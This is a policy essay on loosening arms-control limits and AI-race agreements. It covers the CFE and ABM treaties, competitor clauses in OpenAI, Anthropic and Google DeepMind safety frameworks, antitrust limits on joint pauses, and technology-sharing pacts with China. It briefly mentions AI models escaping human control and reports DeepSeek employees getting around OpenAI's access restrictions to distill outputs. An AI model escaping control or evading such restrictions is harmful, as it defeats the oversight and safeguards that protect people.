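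Russia went back to war in Chechnya a few months after the May 1999 deadline for meeting the new limits, and exceeded them again. That November the parties signed a broader adaptation of the treaty in Istanbul. It replaced the ceilings for two alliances with ceilings for each country, and raised Russia's flank limit on armoured vehicles from 1,380 to 2,140. It also let a country temporarily host forces above its ceiling, usually up to 153 extra tanks, though some countries could take up to 459 in exceptional circumstances.

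The adaptation never came into force. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. The *Consolidated text of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2001), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, still presented the amended text as one that would apply later. Russia ratified the adaptation in 2004 but remained bound by the old flank limits.

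In July 2007 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and in December it stopped accepting inspections and sharing data. Russia objected to the unratified adaptation and the flank limits, but also to NATO's expansion and American military plans in eastern Europe. NATO members kept supplying Russia with data until 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

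The flank agreement contributed to the 11 years of inspections between 1996 and 2007. But Russia was also too poor in the 1990s to rebuild a large army, so it could stay under the overall ceilings without much sacrifice. When its income recovered and its relations with NATO worsened, it had more to gain from leaving. The 1996 concession solved a problem with one region and one war, and was never likely to settle a dispute over NATO membership.

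The adaptation also shows that renegotiation can fail for reasons that have little to do with the temptation to cheat. All 30 governments had agreed on new limits, but a dispute over troops in Georgia and Moldova then blocked them for good. A planned loosening does not need a second ratification, so parties have fewer chances to hold it up over an unrelated issue. Renegotiating an AI agreement between the United States and China would probably run into the same problem, because either country's legislature or leadership could tie new terms to Taiwan or trade.

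### The ABM amendment that Russia refused

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The fear was that a country with a good defence might dare to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty let each side protect two areas, with 100 interceptors per area. In 1974 the two sides cut this to one area. Finke compares the treaty to a possible AI agreement because both sides gave up a potential military advantage by limiting future as well as existing technology.

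For a long time the limit barely constrained the United States. The country closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of finishing it, because the site would have offered little protection against a Soviet attack. The temptation to exceed the limit grew after August 1998, when North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The following year Congress made it national policy to deploy a limited missile defence as soon as the technology was ready.

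The Clinton administration wanted to build the defence without leaving the treaty. It raised the idea of amendments in January 1999. A year later, American negotiators gave Russia a draft that would have let each side defend its whole territory from a single site with up to 100 interceptors. The United States planned to put its site in Alaska. Its negotiators argued that Russia would keep far more warheads than such a system could stop.

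Russia refused, partly because the draft also provided for talks on further changes from March 2001, so 100 interceptors might be only the first step. Russia also worried about the radars, because a country needs years to build a network that can track missiles across a continent but can add interceptors much faster. Permission for a small defence would therefore have put the United States most of the way towards a large one. Planned loosening in an AI agreement has the same difficulty, since a country that builds data centres for a permitted advance can later use them for a forbidden one.

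Russia may also have doubted that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. In April 2000 Russia's parliament approved START II, a treaty that banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but only on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The United States therefore stood to lose START II if it withdrew. In September, after several test failures, Clinton postponed the decision to deploy a national missile defense, and for a few months Russia's refusal to amend the ABM Treaty seemed to have worked.

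George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and wanted to leave the treaty altogether. Talks that autumn about looser rules for testing produced no agreement. In December Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002. In his public statement, which Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from developing protection against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

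No restraint on missile defence remained. A day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, so its ban on multiple-warhead missiles never took effect. Relations still did not collapse. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each.

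Even if Russia had accepted the limit of 100 interceptors, the amendment would not have covered everything the United States wanted to do. The number would have been enough for at least 15 years, since the United States had only 44 interceptors in place against long-range missiles by the end of 2017. But those interceptors stood at two sites, and the United States had also been testing mobile and sea-based defences that the treaty banned.

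The amendment might not have survived American politics anyway. It needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and in April 2000 Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee that would have handled it, promised to block any such deal Clinton made. Bush would then have inherited it, and many of his advisers opposed the treaty on principle and thought the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for it. A change of government therefore explains the treaty's end at least as well as the rigidity of its limits does.

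An escalator clause might have worked better than an amendment, but a trigger written far in advance may loosen a limit when nobody needs it to. Suppose the negotiators in 1972 had agreed that each side could build a 100-interceptor national defence if a third country tested a missile that could reach it. The United States would then not have needed Russia's consent in 2000, when Russia had strong reasons to withhold it. But China tested such a missile in 1980, so the clause would have loosened the limit at a particularly tense moment in the Cold War, 18 years before American pressure to loosen it became serious.

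### The objection that states keep only easy promises

In all three cases, the looser limit was close to what the tempted country already had or planned, so keeping to it would not necessarily have required restraint. The United States named the tonnage in 1938, Russia had to remove only 5 percent of its tanks from the flanks, and the ABM draft would have allowed the defence that Clinton intended to build.

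*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) raises this objection to treaties in general. The paper responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, lack of state capacity, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness instead of sanctions.

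Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but argue that states choose treaties they think they can keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and switches to easier music. The orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, but that doesn't mean rehearsals are useless.

In their view, a treaty's depth is what matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement, and whose discount factor is 0.95. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even a threat to suspend it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement as the cuts get deeper.

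Several arms treaties fit the objection well. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the existing level. Its 1979 successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues note that countries made most of their cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals before ratifying the 1987 Montreal Protocol, although that treaty looks more ambitious.

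Oil tankers provide their best evidence that enforcement matters. Between 1954 and 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. A new convention then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Inspectors can also check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the case supports better monitoring as well as tougher penalties.

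Downs and colleagues' evidence from the naval treaties is mixed. They describe the Washington treaty as both the most ambitious arms agreement and the most violated, which is what their theory predicts for a deep treaty with weak enforcement. Japan built the cruiser Atago 20 percent larger than it announced, and Italy did the same with one of its cruisers. But their most dramatic example, the Yamato, was not a violation, because Japan began building it ten months after the treaty had expired.

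They also concede that the CFE Treaty seems to be an exception, since it required large cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. But they are unsure what would have happened without it. The Soviet Union might have kept those tanks, but it no longer existed by the time the cuts were under way, and Russia might have scrapped many of them anyway. This doubt is fair, but it makes the objection hard to test, because we can't be sure a treaty was shallow without knowing what states would have done in its absence.

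Defenders of shallow treaties can also reply that depth may come later. The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely. Downs and colleagues would point out that the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so it carried a real penalty. Their other leading example is now weaker. They saw the WTO's stronger system for settling disputes as proof that deeper cooperation needs more enforcement, but that system has not worked properly since 2019, and most members still keep most of their tariff promises to each other.

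For a self-enforcing agreement, the most useful reply is that depth, meaning how much the agreement constrains its members, changes over time. The flank limits constrained the Soviet Union little but Russia a great deal once it had a war in the Caucasus. The ABM limit was easy for the United States to keep when missile defences barely worked, but became a burden when the country thought they might work. Compliance statistics mostly describe the easy years, so they are a poor guide to periods of high temptation. This strengthens the warning from Downs and colleagues, but it is also the argument for planned loosening.

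Downs and colleagues describe what amounts to an unwritten escape clause in trade. Political leaders keep penalties low enough that they can still give in to an industry when it applies exceptional pressure. A written clause at least lets the other parties see how much it allows.

Anyone judging an AI agreement should therefore ask how much it reduces AI development, and give little weight to how many countries comply. A compute cap set just above the largest planned training run would have perfect compliance and cause no delay. It could still be worth having, for the same reason as the flank agreement, because inspectors would already be counting chips when the next capability threshold made the cap hard to keep to, and the parties would have a working body in which to agree on a new cap.

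## AI companies' safety rules that loosen if a competitor moves first

Three leading AI developers already have written rules for taking less care when a rival does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards it needs once a model has them. Like the naval escalator clauses, these rules depend on what others build. But each company sets its own rules, so one that loosens its safeguards breaks no agreement. It risks its reputation with staff, customers and governments, and its rivals may loosen their own safeguards in response.

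### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could, for example, fully automate AI research, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI still uses this framework alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance.

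The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a type of ability if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day of its publication.

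OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the stricter measures alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes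 an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or one whose help with research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
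- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. The first also runs out, because a company four months ahead can pause for at most about four months before rivals that keep working catch up. As in the cartel model, the rule requires the least restraint when the temptation is probably greatest. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

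Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate competitor clause, but Google considers rivals' models when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google may also protect a model against theft less strictly than it recommends, for instance if the model's security matches that of comparable models.

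| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic argues that its own models add relatively little | Comparable models have weaker safeguards or security |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; if the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must also approve | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
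| What the company must publish | An acknowledgement of the change | A comparison with rivals, its effect on the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and Anthropic's efforts to get regulation | Nothing specific to rivals |
| What protection remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the two promises to delay | Whatever keeps the risk at a level Google considers acceptable |

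Google's rule is the hardest for outsiders to check. A member of the research group GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's promises apply only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence. Its rule is therefore probably looser in practice, although it requires Anthropic to have more people approve a decision and to publish more detail.

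None of the three companies is known to have used these provisions to lower a safeguard. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change under its clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and in November its chief executive announced a voluntary training delay and waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Google could have considered a rival's weak safeguards in an ordinary release decision without outsiders knowing.

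### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised a very different response to a competitor that moved first. If a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The two would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

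OpenAI's promise to join a careful rival that is close to AGI, instead of trying to overtake it, is a commitment to a shared advance. A leader that trusted the promise would have less reason to rush. But the promise would be hard to rely on, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it would do so when it had the most to lose by giving up the race. Nobody could penalize it for deciding that no rival qualified.

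It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. Its 2025 framework sets out what OpenAI may do about a careless rival but contains no procedure for helping a careful one, and the company seems never to have acted on the promise.

### Credible promises, or excuses

The case for competitor clauses resembles the general case for planned loosening. A company that expects to give way under pressure is better off stating its conditions in advance, so that outsiders can check whether it met them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly argues, about Anthropic's revision, that being honest about a company's constraints is better than making a commitment it will not keep.

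Such a clause may also deter the first careless release. If firm B knows that weakening its safeguards would free firm A to do the same, B has a reason not to go first. This works only if B cares how safe A's models are, or expects A to gain commercially by doing so. A developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated would not be deterred.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic's revision broke a promise, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. GovAI worries that rivals may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

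The timing partly supports the critics. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because of a forecast about rivals, before any rival had put it in the position it feared. It did so by rewriting its policy instead of using an existing clause. A company that can rewrite its own policy can loosen any part of it at any time, and a carefully written competitor clause does little to prevent that.

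### When one firm's loosening triggers the next

Whether loosening spreads depends mainly on how far each firm's safeguards must stay above its rival's and how accurately each firm can judge its rival's safeguards. Suppose firms A and B both have a rule like OpenAI's, and the strength of their safeguards is scored from 0 to 100. Both start at 80, but B then releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 60.

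If A's rule requires it to stay 5 points above B, A can go down to 65. B cannot then go lower, because its own rule would require it to stay 5 points above A, at 70. The sequence therefore stops after one response, with A at 65 and B at 60.

Now suppose each firm underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points. This is plausible because each sees the other's public failures but not all of its internal monitoring.

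| Move | Where the firm thinks its rival is | The firm's new level |
|---|---|---|
| B's careless release | | 60 |
| A responds | 50 | 55 |
| B responds | 45 | 50 |
| A responds again | 40 | 45 |
| B responds again | 35 | 40 |

Each firm believes at every step that it is the more careful of the two. Each response is lower than the last by 5 points, the error minus the required margin, so the cascade continues until safeguards reach zero. If the margin were at least as large as the error, the cascade would stop after A's first response. A fixed minimum that applies whatever rivals do would also stop it. With a minimum of 40, it would end at the last row of the table.

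OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not help much here. If attackers use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, a firm that thinks it is still safer than its rival will also think it is adding no risk. The duties to confirm the facts and share information are more useful because they reduce the error in the firm's comparison with its rival.

Google's rule on protecting models against theft is more exposed to this problem, since it may allow the company to do no more than match its rivals' security. Two firms that always matched each other's security would keep loosening their own if each underestimated the other's even slightly.

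Two firms with Anthropic's rule would be more likely to drop their restraint all at once. Each would hold back while it had strong evidence that the other had contained the risk. If one lost that evidence, it could go ahead, and the other could then do the same. Anthropic's policy can also strengthen safeguards, because the company promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top" of this kind, though he accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is very real.

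The argument that a firm adds little risk by following a careless rival is also much stronger when applied to misuse than to loss of control. A terrorist may need only one poorly protected model. But if each company's models could escape human control independently, every careless company would add to the danger. Suppose B's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and A's has a 1 percent chance, for a combined risk of about 6 percent. If A lets its own risk rise to 5 percent, the combined risk is almost 10 percent.

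Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They list rivals' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards for releasing or internally using models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every type of danger in its framework, including AI that improves itself. The condition about overall risk, if applied honestly, should rule out most loosening for self-improving AI.

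OpenAI's clause, unlike the safeguards in trade agreements, sets no date or condition for returning to the old terms. If OpenAI lowers a safety standard because of one careless release by a rival, the standard could stay low after the rival has improved.

### Why companies cannot easily agree on a joint rule

A joint rule could set a fixed minimum for everyone and let companies check each other's safeguards, which would address the two main causes of a cascade. But US antitrust law prohibits cartels, and a court might regard a joint pause as one. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement and runs little legal risk. The features that would make a joint pause hold, such as firm commitments,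 verification and consequences for defection, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. Even so, a company could face years of litigation and triple damages. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused four AI companies of illegally coordinating to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

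Felstead discusses a compromise in which each company would sign a separate contract with an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses. This would be easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department first, and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address certain security risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters who advised the bill's sponsors, says these terms are strict enough to make abuse highly unlikely. AI companies have also sought a much broader exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump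 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies could use a joint pause to protect their position.

Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but is unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, so the duty would largely remove the antitrust problem. A treaty between governments could do the same if each country put the limits into its own law.

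## Sharing technology so that a rival has less reason to race

A limit on AI development has to give the country in second place a reason to stay there. In the earlier example of two states, a shared advance allowed much more restraint near a threshold because it halved what a cheater could gain. But those states were equals, and the example didn't specify what they would share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs.

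### A pact between a leader and a laggard

The model has two countries, one of which is some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. A discovery brings in a steady income, which the countries split once both have it. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries equally. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI and ends the race. In every later period, the country that made that discovery gains and the other loses.

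Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between the two stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the pact ends permanently and both do whatever they would have done without it.

The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to finish first. Accidents are also rarer, because only one country tries out new technology and the other copies designs that already work.

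While the leader is ahead, however, it approaches transformative AI at the same rate with or without the pact. The pact would therefore do little about dangers from transformative AI itself, such as losing control of it. The advance is also only partly shared, since the leader always has the newest discoveries to itself.

### Why only some gaps allow a pact

If ordinary discoveries earn little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out by itself. If they earn a great deal, no pact holds at any gap. In a middle range, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell, and the leader will share its technology only if it has something to fear from that research. When being first also matters a lot, a pact in this range needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

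In one example, research costs a country 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, which earns 0.9 per period. Each country that does research causes accidents that lower each country's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. A discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and lowers the loser's payoff by 4. The discount factor is 0.95.

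Stafford and Trager find that the pact holds only when the gap is two discoveries. Solving their equations shows how close the decisions are. The values in the table are in present terms and leave out income from discoveries already made. The leader's values are for the moment after a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Leader: shares / refuses | Laggard: holds back / races | Outcome |
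|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 26.8 / 23.7 | −2.4 / 1.7 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 26.8 / 26.0 | −2.4 / −4.7 | Pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | 26.8 / 27.3 | −2.4 / −8.2 | Leader stops sharing |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has about a one in three chance of winning, and it won't give up that chance in exchange for older technology. When the gap is three discoveries, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep the income from its discoveries and put up with the laggard's accidents.

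Lower stakes can prevent a pact. If losing the race costs only 1 per period instead of 4, Stafford and Trager find that the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it no longer fears a race enough. If losing costs 8, the same equations allow a pact only at a gap of three, because a laggard that is two behind would now rather race than accept certain defeat.

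A laggard that is two behind also prefers to race if the chance that the next frontier discovery is transformative rises from 10 to 20 percent. Stafford and Trager keep this chance constant throughout a race, so this compares two separate races. But it suggests that a pact that works when a capability threshold is far off could fail as the threshold approaches, for much the same reason as a rigid limit. The laggard would expect to receive little more technology and would be close to a large loss.

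Reducing the laggard's loss would help more than handing over a few extra discoveries. If the pact could halve that loss of 4 without making the leader worse off, it would also hold at a gap of one. But the leader would have to keep its promise to limit the loss after it had won, when the laggard could no longer punish it.

### Peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager cite as a precedent the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that let five powers keep their bombs and gave everyone else nothing in return.

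The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967. Article IV of the final treaty commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development.

The gap between the two groups seems to have mattered as the model predicts. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to make concessions. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb that help with nuclear power was worth more to them than a weapons programme.

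Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it also helped some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to getting the treaty approved.

Evidence is mixed on whether the help slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite three studies, by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which suggest that countries that received technical help with civilian nuclear work were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The clearest warning came in 1974, when India, which had never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

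But Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian help persuaded some countries to join, because after India's nuclear explosion most major suppliers helped only members of such agreements. These findings are compatible, because nuclear help may make a bomb easier to build while the threat of losing that help makes a bomb less attractive. The two effects are hard to separate, because countries that want a bomb have more reason to seek help, and countries that don't want one give up little by signing the treaty.

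Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Alliances are probably part of the reason, since many countries that gave up the option of a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The United States is not going to play that role for China. Inspectors can also track uranium and plutonium. They could count AI chips in a similar way, but they have no comparable way to track a useful idea about how to train a model.

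### Why China might refuse to come second

In March 2026 the best American AI system was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University figures in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). A lead on a test does not convert into a number of discoveries, and American companies may have stronger unreleased systems. But if the two countries are nearly level, the model predicts that China would reject a pact that guaranteed it second place.

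In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also predict that China would reject any agreement to slow AI development ("pacing") that would keep it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal both countries can accept.

American supporters of a slowdown often also want the US to keep its lead over China. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), for example, calls for serious efforts to make China hold back as well. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times, in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), think that Americans who want to slow down and those who do not are both trying to contain China.

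China's suspicion is reasonable if the pact would work as it does in Stafford and Trager's example. At a gap of two, the pact makes the leader about 12.3 better off than a race would and the laggard only 2.2 better off, so the leader gets roughly 85 percent of the benefit. At a gap of one, the leader would gain 16.6 and the laggard would lose 4.1. Their combined gain would still be positive, so dividing it more fairly could in principle make both better off. But the leader would have to give up more than a few old discoveries, and the laggard would have to believe that the leader would keep doing so.

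A threat instead makes the race less attractive to the laggard. In the example with a gap of one, a penalty of about 0.4 per period for as long as the race lasted would be enough to make the laggard accept the pact. That is less than half of what it spends on research.

The most obvious penalty, though, would be for the United States to throttle China's supply of advanced chips and other American technology, which would make Chinese research slower as well as more expensive. If the American government expected this to secure its lead, it would have less reason to share anything or to slow down. Throttling is therefore more useful for reaching a mutual deal if the United States is willing to lift the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint.

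The threat may also weaken with time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China is determined to make its own AI chips and began trying long before the United States restricted sales. The same article criticizes President Trump for allowing sales of American chips to China while apparently getting nothing back. Allowing those sales shared technology without securing any restraint in exchange, and it used up some of the bargaining power that a threat of throttling needs.

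Even a well-designed offer may fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* considers the Chinese government far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was in 2024 to agree that humans would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons. An equal slowdown may not meet China's objection, because if both countries stop where they are, the one behind stays behind. A deal would probably have to let China catch up in some respects, or give both countries a stake in whatever came next.

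### Access, money or research

The leader could let the laggard use its best AI systems without revealing how they work. This would remove part of the laggard's commercial reason to build a rival system. It would weaken the military reason much less, because no army wants to depend on software that its opponent can monitor and switch off.

That risk became concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run on their own hardware, and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. A laggard that had stopped its own research in return for access would have had no model of its own ready to use instead.

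Access to a powerful model also lets users misuse it and lets a rival train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. According to a disclosure that Just Security describes, employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Offering only older systems would reduce both risks. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose would preserve access to current, safe AI applications while halting dangerous advances. Countries would therefore give up less by joining, but a laggard would get no share in future progress.

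**Economic benefits.** The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, or promise it part of the wealth that AI creates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists promises to share benefits as one possible way for the United States and China to avoid a war over AI. Paying a rival does not spread dangerous knowledge, but Stafford and Trager find that it can fail where sharing technology works.

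If the laggard takes money and stops researching, it falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. At some point it may be so far behind that it would not resume the race even if the payments stopped, so the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and starts racing before then. Expecting that, the leader stops paying earlier still, and the deal may collapse completely. A single large payment is no better, since the laggard can take it and keep racing. Still, only payments work in some cases, including some where discoveries are rare and the leader would need to keep paying for a very long time.

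Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a related difficulty with American promises not to use powerful AI to destroy a rival state. The promise has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger, when its intentions may have changed and sums that look enormous today may be trivial. They think such promises are more feasible if the rival is unsure that AI would give the United States overwhelming power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that no realistic commitment can change what states prefer when they believe their survival is at stake. Money could therefore reduce the temptation to race for profit while doing little to reduce the fear of domination.

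Sharing chips would benefit a laggard economically, but it would also spread capability. The chips would help the laggard run ordinary AI services and would be just as useful for a secret training run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes any deal in which the United States relaxes its chip controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on safety.

Sharing the research itself does the most to reduce the gain from defecting, because a country has less reason to fund work that its partner will soon share. It also keeps the country that is behind close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. But it spreads the most knowledge, and this can't be undone once a country has learned a method.

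The parties can limit this by choosing what to share and when. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all of its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A long delay protects the leader's advantage but gives the laggard more reason to do the work itself.

Safety research looks like the easiest place to start. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Both countries have something to contribute, since the 2026 Carnegie article reports that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's. Shared safety research could prevent accidents, but it would not compensate China for giving up the chance to be first. Some of it would also make AI more capable, because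 a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for almost everything.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had earlier proposed sharing all three through a joint AI laboratory. It would have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would control it equally and split its profits equally through taxes. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to fear a sudden shift in the balance of power.

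They argue that a close race should make both sides more willing to cooperate. They compare it to a footrace in which the winner gets a fortune and the loser dies. A runner with an enormous head start might take part, but two runners at the starting line should call off the race if they can. Stafford and Trager's finding that a laggard may refuse a pact when it is close behind seems to conflict with this. But their laggard can only accept defeat in return for some older technology, whereas a joint laboratory would let both countries avoid losing.

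The leader gives up more in this arrangement, so it will agree only if it believes it could lose the race. An American government that thought its lead was secure would see an equal partnership as a gift to China. Goldstein and Salib wrote after DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match recent American ones.

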